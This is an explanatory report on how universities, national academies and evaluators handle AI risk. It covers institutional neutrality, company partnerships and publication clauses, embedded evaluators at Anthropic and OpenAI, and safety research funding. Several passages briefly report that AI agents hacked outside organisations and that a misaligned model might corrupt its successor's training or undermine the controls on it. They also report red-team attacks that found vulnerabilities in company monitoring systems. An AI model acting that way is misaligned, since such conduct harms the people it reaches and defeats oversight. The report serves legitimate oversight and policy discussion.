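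Some AI-related threats do fit the exception. A government might forbid researchers to publish their tests of a model, or a company might try to shut down a laboratory that embarrassed it. Harvard's leaders have a duty to object when outsiders try to determine which research the university supports, and they may also argue for public funding of research. So Harvard's president could officially ask for money to study AI harms but not for a slowdown in AI development. A neutral university can campaign for the freedom and money it needs to study AI harms, while leaving most public warnings to its members.

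Some other warnings don't raise the issue of neutrality, so it is no reason to withhold them. The Chicago presumption is against opinions on "the political and social issues of the day". A university hospital that tells its patients not to trust a chatbot's painkiller doses isn't giving such an opinion, and neither is a laboratory that tells a company its safeguards have failed.

Neutrality is hardest to defend when a danger is catastrophic and only political action could address it. Chicago's rule is a presumption, so strong enough evidence could override it. One reasonable test would be whether nearly all of the university's relevant experts agreed, since an official statement would then put few dissenters under pressure. AI researchers are far from that level of agreement about the risk of catastrophe.

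### Buying the product and hosting the company

A neutral university still has to decide whether to buy chatbot licences for its students and whether to let an AI company open a laboratory on campus. The AAUP holds that no investment decision is neutral, and the same reasoning applies to purchases and leases. The AAUP quoted the legal scholar Janet Halley, who warned that when a university invokes neutrality while taking corporate action, it produces "non-transparency", and that neutrality "could become institutional deception". Harvard's working group set investments aside. The American Council of Trustees and Alumni, which supports neutrality, criticised the group for this in *Institutional Neutrality* (2024).

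Buying a chatbot implies that a university thinks the product useful and safe enough for students, but not that the university has taken a side on whether future systems could escape human control or how governments should regulate them. Hosting a company's laboratory goes further, because it lends the company some of the university's reputation and gives administrators a reason not to offend it. One reader of Times Higher Education commented that no institution with gas boilers is neutral on climate change. That standard would make neutrality impossible, but the comment is a fair criticism of a university that uses neutrality to avoid questions about its contracts. A university that claims to be neutral on AI should publish the terms of its deals with AI companies and leave its professors free to call those deals a mistake.

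### Whether silence is a position

Critics of neutrality argue that an institution takes a side by staying silent, because people may read its silence as a sign that its experts aren't concerned. The other co-chair at Harvard, the philosopher Alison Simmons, accepted part of this criticism. She told the Harvard Gazette that not speaking "is itself a speech act", and that the university needs a compelling reason to stay silent.

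The neutralists' best answer depends on consistency. If a university president never comments on wars, elections or new technologies, people can't infer anything about AI from the president's silence on it, just as they can't infer anything from a judge's refusal to discuss a pending case. A president who condemns an invasion but ignores AI can't use this defence. Feldman made a similar point when he said that if Harvard speaks on some issues, many people feel it is ignoring others.

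Neutralists can also argue that a university isn't silent as long as its professors are speaking, but this argument works only if some of them study the danger. A university with nobody working on loss of control can't claim that it left the subject to its experts, so neutrality doesn't release it from a duty to study. Chance Layton of the National Association of Scholars, who is sympathetic to neutrality, told The College Fix that it is necessary in most circumstances but can become "an easy fallback" for avoiding pressing issues.

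### What a neutral university owes its critics

Under the Chicago doctrine, a professor who publishes an alarming result about an AI system has to defend it in public without the university's endorsement. This is fair only if the university supports the professor in other ways. The Kalven committee didn't say what "the fullest freedom" requires in practice, but the main requirements follow from its reasoning.

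Job security is one protection for researchers who warn about AI harms. A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for serious cause, so a complaint from an AI company shouldn't end the professor's career. Doctoral students and researchers on short contracts don't have this protection, though they often run the experiments. A comparable safeguard for them would be a promise that their funding will continue while the university looks into a complaint.

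Researchers also need lawyers. If a company threatens to sue a student for testing its model in violation of its terms of use, the student faces the company's legal department without one of their own. The university can pay for the student's defence without endorsing the finding, just as a public defender represents a client without vouching for them.

Finally, the university must not punish people for unwelcome findings. It can investigate suspected data fabrication, but it should not open an investigation because a result upset a donor. It also should not publicly disown the researcher. The AAUP considers a university's condemnation of its own professors far more likely to intimidate people than an ordinary official statement. A president who publicly calls a professor's warning about AI irresponsible therefore breaks neutrality in an especially harmful way.

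In the AAUP's account, American university presidents developed the idea of institutional neutrality around 1900 to protect reform-minded professors from businessmen who financed the universities and wanted those professors fired. William Rainey Harper, the president of the University of Chicago, said in 1901 that professors' public statements represented only their own opinions. A president today could give the same answer to an AI company that complains about a critical study. That answer would be harder to give if the university had officially endorsed some professors' warnings, because the company could then ask why it hadn't disowned the critical study.

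### Neutrality by government order

Neutrality protects scholars less well when the state imposes it. PEN America, a free-expression group, listed cases that followed state laws requiring or prompting neutrality policies. The University of Florida barred its faculty from using university email to discuss topics that "polarize or divide society". Weber State University in Utah told speakers at a conference on censorship not to take sides when describing legislation, and the organisers cancelled the event. A computer scientist who used university email to warn colleagues about a disputed AI risk could easily break a rule like the University of Florida's.

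On October 1, 2025, the Trump administration tried to extend neutrality nationally by offering nine universities preferential access to federal research money if they signed its *Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education* (2025). The compact's fourth section would have required employees acting as university representatives to abstain from "actions or speech relating to societal and political events" unless the events directly affected the university. The rule covered every department, centre and institute, but individuals could still comment in their own names.

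The compact was stricter than the policies it resembled. A footnote approvingly quoted Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, on her university's restraint, but Dartmouth lets departments make statements within their academic expertise, and the compact did not. The Justice Department would have reviewed compliance, and a university found in violation would have had to return all the federal money advanced to it that year. An AI safety centre that officially recommended slowing AI development could have put its whole university's federal funding at risk.

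Seven of the nine universities, including Dartmouth and MIT, refused the compact, and Vanderbilt and the University of Texas at Austin had not publicly answered by mid-November, according to Neely (2025) in *Washington Update*. The refusals are examples of the Chicago exception in use. Steptoe's *White House Looks to Seize Control of Higher Education Policy* quotes Beong-Soo Kim, interim president of the University of Southern California, who objected that tying research benefits to the compact would undermine free inquiry. His objection was an official statement on a political matter, but even a strict neutralist could approve of it because the government was threatening the university's mission. ACTA (2025) called the compact "government overreach", although it urges universities to adopt neutrality.

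The administration then opened the offer to all colleges, as Steptoe's *Update on the Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education* reported. On August 3, 2026, Education Secretary Linda McMahon wrote to university presidents and board chairs, asking how they were addressing seven issues, according to Storey (2026), in *Thoughts on Secretary McMahon's New Letter to Universities*. The issues include open discourse and intellectual pluralism, and McMahon also asked each institution for a statement of allegiance to its educational mission, as The Cavalier Daily's *New Education Department letter urges university reforms* (2026) reported. In a joint response, the AAUP and the American Federation of Teachers call the letter "Trump Compact 2.0" (AFT, 2026). Universities have until the end of 2026 to answer, according to KPRC AM 950's *Trump Officials Send Universities Second Policy Proposal*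 (2026).

### What Oxford and Washington did in autumn 2026

When AI companies' warnings dominated the news in September 2026, the University of Washington published the views of five of its researchers in UW News' *Q&A* (2026). They disagreed about the incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, found the hacks somewhat alarming but blamed missing safeguards and audits rather than a "runaway AI". Ryan Calo, a law professor, was a little suspicious of the companies' timing but still found the behaviour concerning. Chirag Shah, an information scientist, feared that such security problems could be more devastating than AI's other harms and leave no time to react.

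Oxford published pieces by named academics under the label "Expert Comment". In one from September, Osborne and Barez (2026) called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. In another from October, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued that the public, which funds and fuels AI, should demand more than promises of economic growth.

Both universities presented these as the views of the people named, not as their own. This is close to what the Kalven committee had in mind, and readers in Washington's case could see where the experts differed. But a press office chooses whom to ask and how to frame the debate, and Washington's called warnings of extinction "Terminator-esque claims" in its introduction. One of the five experts, the computer scientist Noah Smith, is also the university's vice provost for AI. Smith said that "we don't know enough about the cage the beast was in" to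 judge the broader risk. Under Harvard's guidance, an official of that rank should expect people to hear such a remark as the university's own.

### Why an academy may stand differently

The Chicago argument depends on what universities are for and how much power they have over their members. A national academy differs in both respects. Congress chartered the US National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to report on scientific questions when government departments asked. Most members of an academy earn their living elsewhere, so they don't risk their salaries by dissenting from a report on AI. An academy also has the mechanism that the Kalven committee thought a university lacked, because it can appoint a committee, send the draft to outside reviewers and print any dissent along with the conclusions.

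An academy with good evidence of a serious AI danger therefore has less excuse for official silence than a university, which can point to what its professors are saying. But a duty to answer questions doesn't oblige an academy to volunteer warnings, and one that depends largely on government commissions may stay silent if ministers prefer not to ask. An independent institute founded to study AI risk falls somewhere in between. Its staff knew its purpose when they joined, so an official warning imposes less on them, but they depend on the institute for their jobs and need the same protection as professors if they disagree with the warning.

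## The case for working with AI companies and the case for keeping away

Universities and independent institutes that study AI risks both have to decide whether to work with AI companies. The decision matters more for the institutes, because the companies hold most of the evidence they need.

### What a partner can find

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the clearest argument for working inside the companies. Its publisher, Apollo Research, tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo pointed out that outside evaluators until recently often saw only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that a company was about to release. But companies use new models internally long before releasing them, and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, might use that time to corrupt the training of its successor.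 Much also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model in use, and evaluators can't learn about these by testing the model alone. In Apollo's view, tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the hacking of Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

Apollo was preparing to become an evaluator of this kind, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion. But the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, supports it. METR's *Updates* report that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the internal systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Outsiders could hardly have found these flaws, since neither company opens its internal monitoring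 to the public. The companies could also start repairs at once, so a partner can prevent harm even when it can't tell the public everything.

Universities have practical reasons to work with AI companies, since a partnership can bring grants, jobs for graduates, and computing power that the universities lack.

### What a partner can lose

A company that controls access can slow its research partner's work, ask for changes to the partner's papers or end the arrangement. Even if the company does none of this, the partner has a reason not to offend it. The company also benefits from the partner's reputation, whether or not the partner has found the company's products safe. Researchers who have no agreement with the company have less access, but they can publish everything they find.

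Guest, van Rooij and colleagues made the case for keeping away in *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, an open letter to the boards of Dutch universities on June 27, 2025. The 31 academics, about half of them at Radboud University in Nijmegen, called on the boards to reconsider "any direct financial relationships" with AI companies. They also demanded that universities resist the introduction of AI into their own software, ban it for student assignments, stop normalising the industry's hype, strengthen the freedom of staff to enforce these principles, and sustain critical thinking about AI without the conflicts of interest that industry funding causes.

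The letter compares AI companies to the tobacco and petroleum industries. The tobacco comparison fits the products poorly, since chatbots can be useful in ways cigarettes mostly can't. It fits the companies better as sponsors of research, because AI companies also profit when researchers find their products harmless. Guest and colleagues weakened their case by calling AI models useless to universities and denying that the technology can do what companies advertise. That denial has become harder to defend, given the mathematical problems AI has since solved. The argument for independence doesn't depend on either claim, though, and arguably becomes stronger as AI systems become more powerful.

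The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) reached a related view by looking at working conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) draws on a December 2024 survey to which an AAUP committee invited 5,000 randomly chosen members. About 500 answered, and 71 percent of them said that administrators overwhelmingly led decisions about AI on their campus. Because only about ten percent responded, people who were unhappy about AI may be overrepresented. The committee cautioned that the results don't necessarily represent all members, let alone all US academics.

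The AAUP committee wanted staff and students to elect a committee to review purchases of educational technology, with money for its own evaluations and the power to make the university cancel a harmful contract. It also wanted academic workers to be able to read the contracts and vendors to accept liability for harm. It didn't ask universities to refuse all dealings with technology companies. With an elected committee of this kind, a university could buy a product and still have someone on campus whose job is to look for its faults.

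Each side can therefore claim to serve the public better. Suppose a company's research partner finds ten serious flaws in its model and may publish four, while an outsider finds three and may publish them all. The partner tells the public more, and the company can fix the other six. But if the worst flaw is among those six and the company doesn't fix it, the public may be worse off than with no partnership, because people will assume that somebody has checked the model.

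### What universities have signed

In some deals the company pays. OpenAI announced its NextGenAI consortium in March 2025, promising 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford, $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to its models. An even split would give each about $3.3 million, a small sum for Harvard. In return, OpenAI gets research done with its tools and can list some of the world's most trusted universities as partners.

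In other partnerships, the university pays the company. A month earlier, California State University had announced that it would provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 employees, under an 18-month contract worth about $17 million, or roughly $32 a person. The students get the product cheaply, and OpenAI gets half a million potential users, many of whom will soon be choosing software at work. The AAUP cited this partnership, and one that Arizona State University announced with OpenAI in January 2024, as signs of how entrenched AI would become in higher education. A paying customer can end the relationship more easily than a laboratory that depends on a grant, but the administrators who bought the product have a reason to hope that their professors don't find it harmful.

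The University of California, Los Angeles, has a larger deal that concerns hardware. Its engineering school launched a $125 million semiconductor hub in 2026 with Applied Materials, Broadcom, GlobalFoundries, Meta and Synopsys, according to *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), a column by Amelia Zai in the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin. Meta builds AI models, and the other four supply chips or the tools to design and make them. Research on chips is unlikely to reveal that a chatbot gives bad advice, so the hub's researchers should rarely have to warn about a partner's model. But the hub does give the school a stake in the continued growth of AI. Zai asked researchers with such partners to weigh the consequences of their work even when this challenges their ambitions. Lucy Avetisyan, co-chair of the university's AI committee, told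 Zai that the field needs people "who can both build these systems and question them".

### The clauses that decide whether a partner can warn

A few clauses in a deal determine whether the university can warn anyone, and the deal's size matters little. For example, a doctoral student might discover that a chatbot recommends lethal doses of painkillers when the student's hospital has a research contract with the company that makes it.

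Research contracts commonly let a sponsor read a manuscript a month or two before publication, so that it can remove confidential information and apply for patents. The delay does little harm to a paper on chip design, but if a student finds that a hospital's AI system is dangerous, patients could die while the sponsor reads the paper. A careful contract would exempt urgent dangers from the delay, so that the hospital could alert regulators and patients on the day of the discovery.

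The definition of confidential information matters at least as much. If it covers everything the company hands over, the student may be able to report that the chatbot is dangerous but not publish the records that prove it. Ownership of the results can have the same effect, because a university that doesn't own its findings may need permission to publish them. A veto is more drastic and easier to spot. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic "had the right to veto publication of this review". Anthropic neither blocked the review nor removed anything from it. Readers know this only because the reviewers said so in the review itself, which might not have been published if Anthropic had used its veto.

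The termination clause may matter most, because a company that can end the arrangement at any time doesn't need a veto. It can withdraw access before the follow-up study. Confidentiality obligations usually outlast the contract, so the student could lose the data and still be unable to talk about it. A clause that kept the student from warning patients would clearly fail the UN committee's public-interest test for limits on publishing, but few people can apply that test when universities keep the contracts private.

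### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most detailed public terms come from independent research organisations that have placed staff inside AI companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all the evidence on safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wanted outsiders to see that evidence and publish "reasoned conclusions" instead.

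OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays Transluce no fee.

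These pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the newsletter writer Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

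The terms on publication differ a good deal, even between assessments at the same company:

| Assessment | What the company can hold back | What the evaluators can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | The whole review or any part of it | They disclosed the terms and said that Anthropic had removed nothing |
| METR's reports on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it |
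| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Only information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Whether they think the redactions are justified |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI or other evidence confirms it | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit the conclusions |

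The terms for METR's embedded team are the most favourable to someone who wants to warn. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gave up the right to block publication but can redact categories including customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture.

Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask for redactions but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This clause is valuable but will be hard to enforce, because an embarrassing finding will often rest on evidence that really is confidential. The rule about information from employees could also cause problems. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.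 If OpenAI refuses to attest to it, Apollo can tell the public about the refusal.

Transluce accepted the heaviest restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. Yet Apollo expects some of the worst dangers to arise during internal use, before anyone outside has seen the model. OpenAI did agree that an unredacted version of the findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a warning would reach people with authority over the company. But the terms that Transluce published don't specify what the committee must do with a warning, just as the Hessian law that sends dangerous results to a university's own senate doesn't specify what the senate must do with them.

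### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR publicly contradicted Anthropic before it had staff on site. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Anthropic was expected to revise the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. On the evidence in the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. The extra access therefore worked in the company's favour, which shows that evaluators who see more don't always become more alarmed.

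The sharper test came in November. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

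This matters because companies set thresholds in their safety policies at which they must take further precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It is unclear whether the review influenced the timing.

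METR published its own estimate on the same day as the review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

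Access helped METR's evaluators avoid taking what they heard at face value. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa explained that METR treated this as very loose evidence, because people can work much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate. For example, an experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for a training run.

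Readers can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The public can see the calculation from benchmark scores, which put the recent rate of progress at 1.9 times the earlier one, though other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. It can't see the analysis of what might slow progress down, whose loss Mowshowitz (2026) regretted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR also reported finding no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and without that analysis readers have to take much of this finding on trust.

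Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for the same reason. The safety argument is real, because if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing how Anthropic sped it up could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence serves each purpose. One remedy would be to show everything to a body that doesn't compete with Anthropic. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the company.

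The November redactions don't show how the new arrangement at Anthropic will work. They were made to an assessment that METR began in August, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The categories announced in October are far narrower. If the next reports have equally large gaps, the new categories will have made little difference.

### Whether an evaluator on site is independent

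Anthropic has likened its arrangement with METR to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before the arrangement began. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with ties that close would be disqualified from auditing a client. Gyges also argued that METR had too few people and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave them.

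METR's reviews are evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, since a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to tell the public that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold. METR also took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR doesn't need the company's money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank examiner, whom a bank can't dismiss over inconvenient findings because the law requires the examination. METR reviews Anthropic by invitation, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back, or invited by the next company, has a reason to be careful about how it phrases bad news.

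Even if evaluators were honest and well staffed, the public would still have to rely on their judgement. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for this. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to keep them, but nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. On this argument, other researchers need to see the evidence as well as the evaluators' conclusions, so that they can dispute the methods and eventually agree on some. University scientists could do much of that work without joining any company, if the companies release the evidence.

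## Who pays for AI safety research, and what funding rules require

Independent scientists need funding to check how dangerous AI systems are. Funders also influence which dangers they study, because few researchers can spend years on a question no one will fund.

### How much AI research is about safety

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cited an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. More recent counts range from about 3 to about 12 percent. The field has grown, but the counts differ mainly because they are based on different definitions of safety and different collections of papers.

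Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used the largest collection, which covers English-language research articles on all kinds of AI. The observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 2 percent of these articles from 2018 to 2023 were safety research. Its *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems do what they are meant to do in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, but leaves out most privacy research and much of the work on public policy.

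The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* has newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, and lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors. Dividing the number of safety articles by the observatory's totals for all AI articles gives 4.5 percent for the United States, 1.5 percent for China and roughly 3 percent worldwide. By comparison, about 10 percent of AI articles in those years had a medical application, according to the observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

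Counts of papers at leading conferences give higher figures. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. It defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By that definition, safety rose from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when it overtook research on AI ethics, at 6.0 percent. Ethics included discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. The broad meaning of safety covers both categories, which together made up 12.4 percent of papers in 2025.

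In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) reached a similar total by a different method. They searched conference papers for keywords, including ones on factual accuracy and hate speech, and found that about 12 percent concerned safety in 2025, up from 9 percent in 2022. The growth looks much slower than in Silva's count because hate speech and false answers were already popular subjects in 2022. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a narrow definition like Silva's and reports that safety's share of papers at three machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes one conference that had not yet taken place.

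| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory | All English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | Broad, including robustness, explainability and bias | About 3% |
| Silva, safety alone | Ten conferences, 2025 | Narrow: misalignment, misuse, loss of control, catastrophe | 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Two conferences, 2026 | Narrow | 8.3% |
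| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading AI conferences, 2025 | Broad, including factual accuracy and hate speech | About 12% |
| Silva, safety and ethics | Ten conferences, 2025 | Narrow definition plus discrimination, privacy and accountability | 12.4% |

One of the broadest definitions gives the lowest share because the observatory divides by all AI articles, including thousands that use AI to read scans or forecast demand for electricity, and few of those have any reason to discuss safety. The conferences attract people who build and study the models, so their figures are more informative for judging whether the people closest to the technology are examining its dangers. However, the conference figures miss the workshop papers, preprints and reports in which much safety research appears.

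The number of safety papers can rise while some subjects get little study. In Silva's count, three subjects made up 72 percent of safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in six years were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Research on everyday harms has gaps too. Chalkidis and Søgaard found 10 papers among 18,000 in 2025 on harm to users' thinking or mental health, and none on the loss of skills through reliance on AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that 6 percent of the academic papers reviewed, and 4 percent of the corporate ones, dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion and medical or financial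 use. If universities have a duty to study AI harms, they could meet it better by studying these neglected subjects than by publishing more on those that already get the most papers.

### Where the money comes from

Britain's AI Security Institute runs one of the largest public programmes. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million to pay for research on making AI systems act as people intend. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

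Companies and philanthropies also fund AI safety research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists £5.6 million from OpenAI for the Alignment Project. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, British research agencies, Australian and Canadian bodies, and several philanthropies. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to run other academic grants. A university can hardly rely on such uncertain funding to hire a permanent lecturer.

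The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes its two smaller schemes. The Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI, and the Systemic Safety Grants support 20 projects on what happens when hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend on AI. Singapore ties public money more closely to a university. Its national AI safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million. This arrangement gives safety researchers steadier jobs than a one-year grant, but it makes a university laboratory partly a government body.

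In July 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to Resolution, an alignment nonprofit founded a month earlier. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). The grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, the British fund, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which gives the company's £5.6 million as $7.5 million.

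Other foundations give less. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in 2026, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Universities pursue this money. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) describes a March seminar where Ohio State University briefed its faculty on AI grants from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

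Most of the growth in safety papers has come from people with no link to a known safety organisation or funder. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The method misses perhaps a tenth of the links, too few to change this conclusion. Ordinary university salaries and general research grants must have paid for much of the rest, which suggests that universities can do more safety research without waiting for a special fund.

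### What funders can require

A funder can reserve a sum or a share of its budget for safety research, which pays for people to study AI's dangers full time. It can also attach a condition to every AI grant, such as requiring applicants to assess the harm their work might do, as Stanford has done for some of its own AI grants. A condition reaches researchers who would never apply to a safety fund, but they may respond with only a page of reassuring text.

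The Alignment Project earmarks its funding and attaches conditions. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* requires proposals to be relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", with tangible outputs and a plan for getting them to people who can use them. Applicants should also consider how the research fits the needs of industry or regulators. These conditions help researchers who want to build a better safeguard, but may put off those who suspect that no safeguard will work, since a negative result is hard to present as an output that industry needs.

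Winners of the institute's own grants get a standard agreement that they can't negotiate. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on their milestones. This protects taxpayers from paying for work that isn't done, but the university has to cover salaries until the money arrives. Milestones can also discourage a team from setting aside planned work to investigate an unexpected danger, unless the funder agrees to change the milestones quickly. Other funders in the coalition may set different terms and score applications by their own criteria.

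A condition of open publication requires researchers to make their results available to everyone. This helps with warnings because neither the sponsor nor an embarrassed university can quietly withhold a finding. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks research funders and professional bodies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement. That rule is sensible for a theorem but would be too slow for an urgent hazard, so it needs the same exception for urgent dangers as a company's research contract.

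A university might refuse gifts from AI companies, an option that the Dutch academics who wrote to their boards in 2025 wanted them to consider. It might also cap what a safety centre takes from any one donor. Resolution would exceed such a cap at first, because Coefficient Giving is its only funder, though it plans to raise money from others later. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions don't depend on what its research finds.

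### The proposal to spend a third on safety

The most ambitious proposal to earmark research money came from 25 experts, including Bengio and Hinton, in the final version of their paper, published in Science on May 20, 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this share as comparable to what the same bodies spend on making AI more capable, which is true only if much of the rest goes to something else, such as applications.

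They argued that problems like overseeing a system more skilled than its overseers won't disappear as developers use more computing power, and may get worse. Many of these problems had received so little work that more might bring quick progress. They also thought that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* quotes one of them, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, as saying that a third "should be the minimum". It also contrasts the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget at the time, $10 million, with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

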